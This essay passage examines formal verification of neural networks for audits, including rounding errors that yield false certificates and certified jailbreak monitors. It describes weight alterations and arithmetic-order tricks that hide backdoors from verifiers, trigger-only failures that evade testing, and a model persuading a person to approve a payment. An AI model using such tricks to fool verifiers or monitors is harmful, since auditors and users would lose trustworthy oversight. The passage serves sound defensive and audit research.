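Auditors can define other properties. Bollig's example is fairness, meaning that a network ignores sensitive features when it assigns credit or jobs. Stating this property requires two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in the sensitive feature. The competition's new property language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express such comparisons, even between different networks. An auditor could use it to ask whether a compressed model always gives the same label as the original.

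The competition's safeNLP benchmark shows how far current practice gets with text. It covers two tasks, recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and recognising medical queries. Its creators, Marco Casadio and colleagues, reworded each sentence by changing letters and words and by asking a language model for paraphrases. They used another model, Sentence-BERT, to turn every version into a vector, reduced each vector to 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the vectors for each sentence. The property to verify is that a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the right label everywhere in the box.

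Such a proof covers infinitely many vectors, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and much of the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also does not cover Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the classifier.

### Rounding

Most verifiers prove statements about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, so a proved statement can be false for the network as it runs. Consider the one-neuron network h(t+1) = max(0, h(t) + x(t)), starting at 0 with every input equal to 1. In exact arithmetic, the state after t steps is t, which can be proved by induction for every t. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the state never gets past 256, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it back to 256. The statement "after 400 steps, the state is above 300" can therefore be proved for exact arithmetic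 even though it is false when the network runs in bfloat16.

Researchers have known for some time that rounding affects verification. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a way to find inputs on which verified networks fail. The case Murray documents is more surprising because the certifier computes with exact fractions, has a formal proof of correctness and uses the cautious Lipschitz bounds described above, which one might expect to absorb small rounding errors.

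In three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at tiny perturbations, between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, and found none when searching at the perturbation sizes people normally use. When the same networks ran in a 16-bit format, false certificates appeared at perturbations thousands of times larger, up to 9 × 10^−3.

Murray then altered the weights of the handwritten-digit classifier to add one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, so the certifier does not detect them. In floating-point arithmetic, the small numbers lose their last digits when added to the large ones. The altered network still classifies 98.33 percent of test images correctly, compared with 98.40 percent before, and the certifier passes 9,549 of 10,000 images at the standard perturbation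 size. For 24 of these, Murray found a permitted perturbation that changes the label. The same change to a CIFAR10 classifier produced 370 false certificates, 7.9 percent of the total.

Audits are exposed to this attack because the developer supplies the weights. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, go further by exploiting the order in which a computer adds numbers. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. A network can use such a difference to detect which machine it is running on and change its behaviour. All the verifiers tested in the paper missed these backdoors.

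A faster verifier that assumes real-number arithmetic would still miss rounding errors. Murray computes a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs, adds it to the Lipschitz bound, and issues a certificate only if the winning score's lead exceeds the sum. This method rejected all the false certificates found earlier, and it rejected few valid ones except on CIFAR10. Murray's theory covers feedforward networks whose activations introduce no rounding, such as ReLU, so it should apply to an unrolled ReLU recurrent network but not to the sigmoid gates of an LSTM.

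### Certifying a small monitor

Instead of verifying a whole language model, one could verify a small classifier that screens its inputs. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies such monitors. The formal part concerns a purely linear state-space model that labels comments as toxic or safe:

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B u(t), s(t) = C h(t) + D u(t),

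where u(t) is the vector for the current token and the sign of the final s decides the label. Thapliyal follows a lower and an upper bound for each entry of the state. If ‖A‖, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, is below 1, the model is a contraction, so changing every input number by at most δ has a limited effect on the state however long the text is. A training penalty for values of ‖A‖ above 1 raised the share of certified examples from 41 to 59 percent.

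These bounds are too wide when contributions cancel, although Thapliyal calls them exact. If two state entries both equal the latest input and the score is their difference, the score is always 0, yet the bounds allow it to reach 2δ in either direction. The exact range is easy to compute. The score of a linear model is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so it can change by at most δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This formula works for any A at any fixed length, so certification is possible even when ‖A‖ ≥ 1, contrary to Thapliyal's claim.

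The second part of the study tests a monitor for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The monitor has 54,049 parameters and two state-space layers, and it reads the token vectors of a small language model. It caught every attack in six families from one benchmark and about 99 percent of the harmful prompts in two other benchmarks. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the study didn't test the monitor against an attacker who adapts to it. Thapliyal's proof covers only the linear monitor, not this one.

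Logistic regression on the average of the token vectors matched or beat the monitor on every measure of detection. It is also the easiest detector to certify here. Its score before the final threshold is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the formula for the linear model gives it an exact certificate. Thapliyal argues that the monitor is still worth having because simple detectors of this kind offer no formal certificate, but that is not true of logistic regression.

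### The dispute over audits

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, derived from a mathematical model of the world and a definition of acceptable effects. The best argument for such guarantees is that tests can miss a deliberately hidden failure. If a model misbehaves only after ten particular tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000, a random ten-token prompt has about a 1 in 10^54 chance of triggering the failure. Aviation already requires more than testing. Collins Aerospace, which contributed a benchmark to the competition, notes that authorities approve safety-critical aircraft functions only after high-assurance verification. Liang and colleagues add that the probability of satisfying a property is far more useful than a yes or no.

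The probability of an error depends on how the inputs arise, so a proved error rate of 0.1 percent on typical prompts gives little protection against an attacker who searches for a prompt that fails and then reuses it. A guarantee for every input in a set avoids this problem, but someone has to define the set and the acceptable outputs. None of the methods above has produced a useful bound of either type for a whole language model.

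Sceptics think that formal proof can't establish the properties that matter. Bollig remarks that anyone who could define a picture of a dog would hardly need the network, and harm is even harder to define. Szász and colleagues show that even a well-defined property may fail on the deployed machine. ARC's mechanistic estimates don't require a proof, but they still require a formal definition of the right answer.

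This is a strong objection to certifying that a language model is harmless, but it doesn't apply to every safety requirement. For example, an AI agent might be required to get a person's approval before sending a payment. Ordinary software between the agent and the bank can enforce this requirement, and a proof about that software holds whatever the agent does. This limits what a harmful model can do, although the model could still persuade someone to approve the payment.

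Supporters of certified monitors accept that current tools cannot verify the main model. Casadio and colleagues suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems. This fits what the tools can do, since a monitor with 50,000 parameters is smaller than many networks in the competition. If every prompt has to pass through the monitor, a proof about the monitor covers every prompt.

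The proof usually covers only stability, meaning that small changes to a prompt's vectors don't change the monitor's verdict. It doesn't show that the verdict is right. If the monitor misses an attack, a certificate for that prompt shows only that the monitor will also miss slightly altered versions. Auditors would prefer a proof that the monitor catches every attack of some type, but that requires an exact description of the type. For the types that are easiest to describe, such as prompts containing a listed phrase, a text search can find them without a network.
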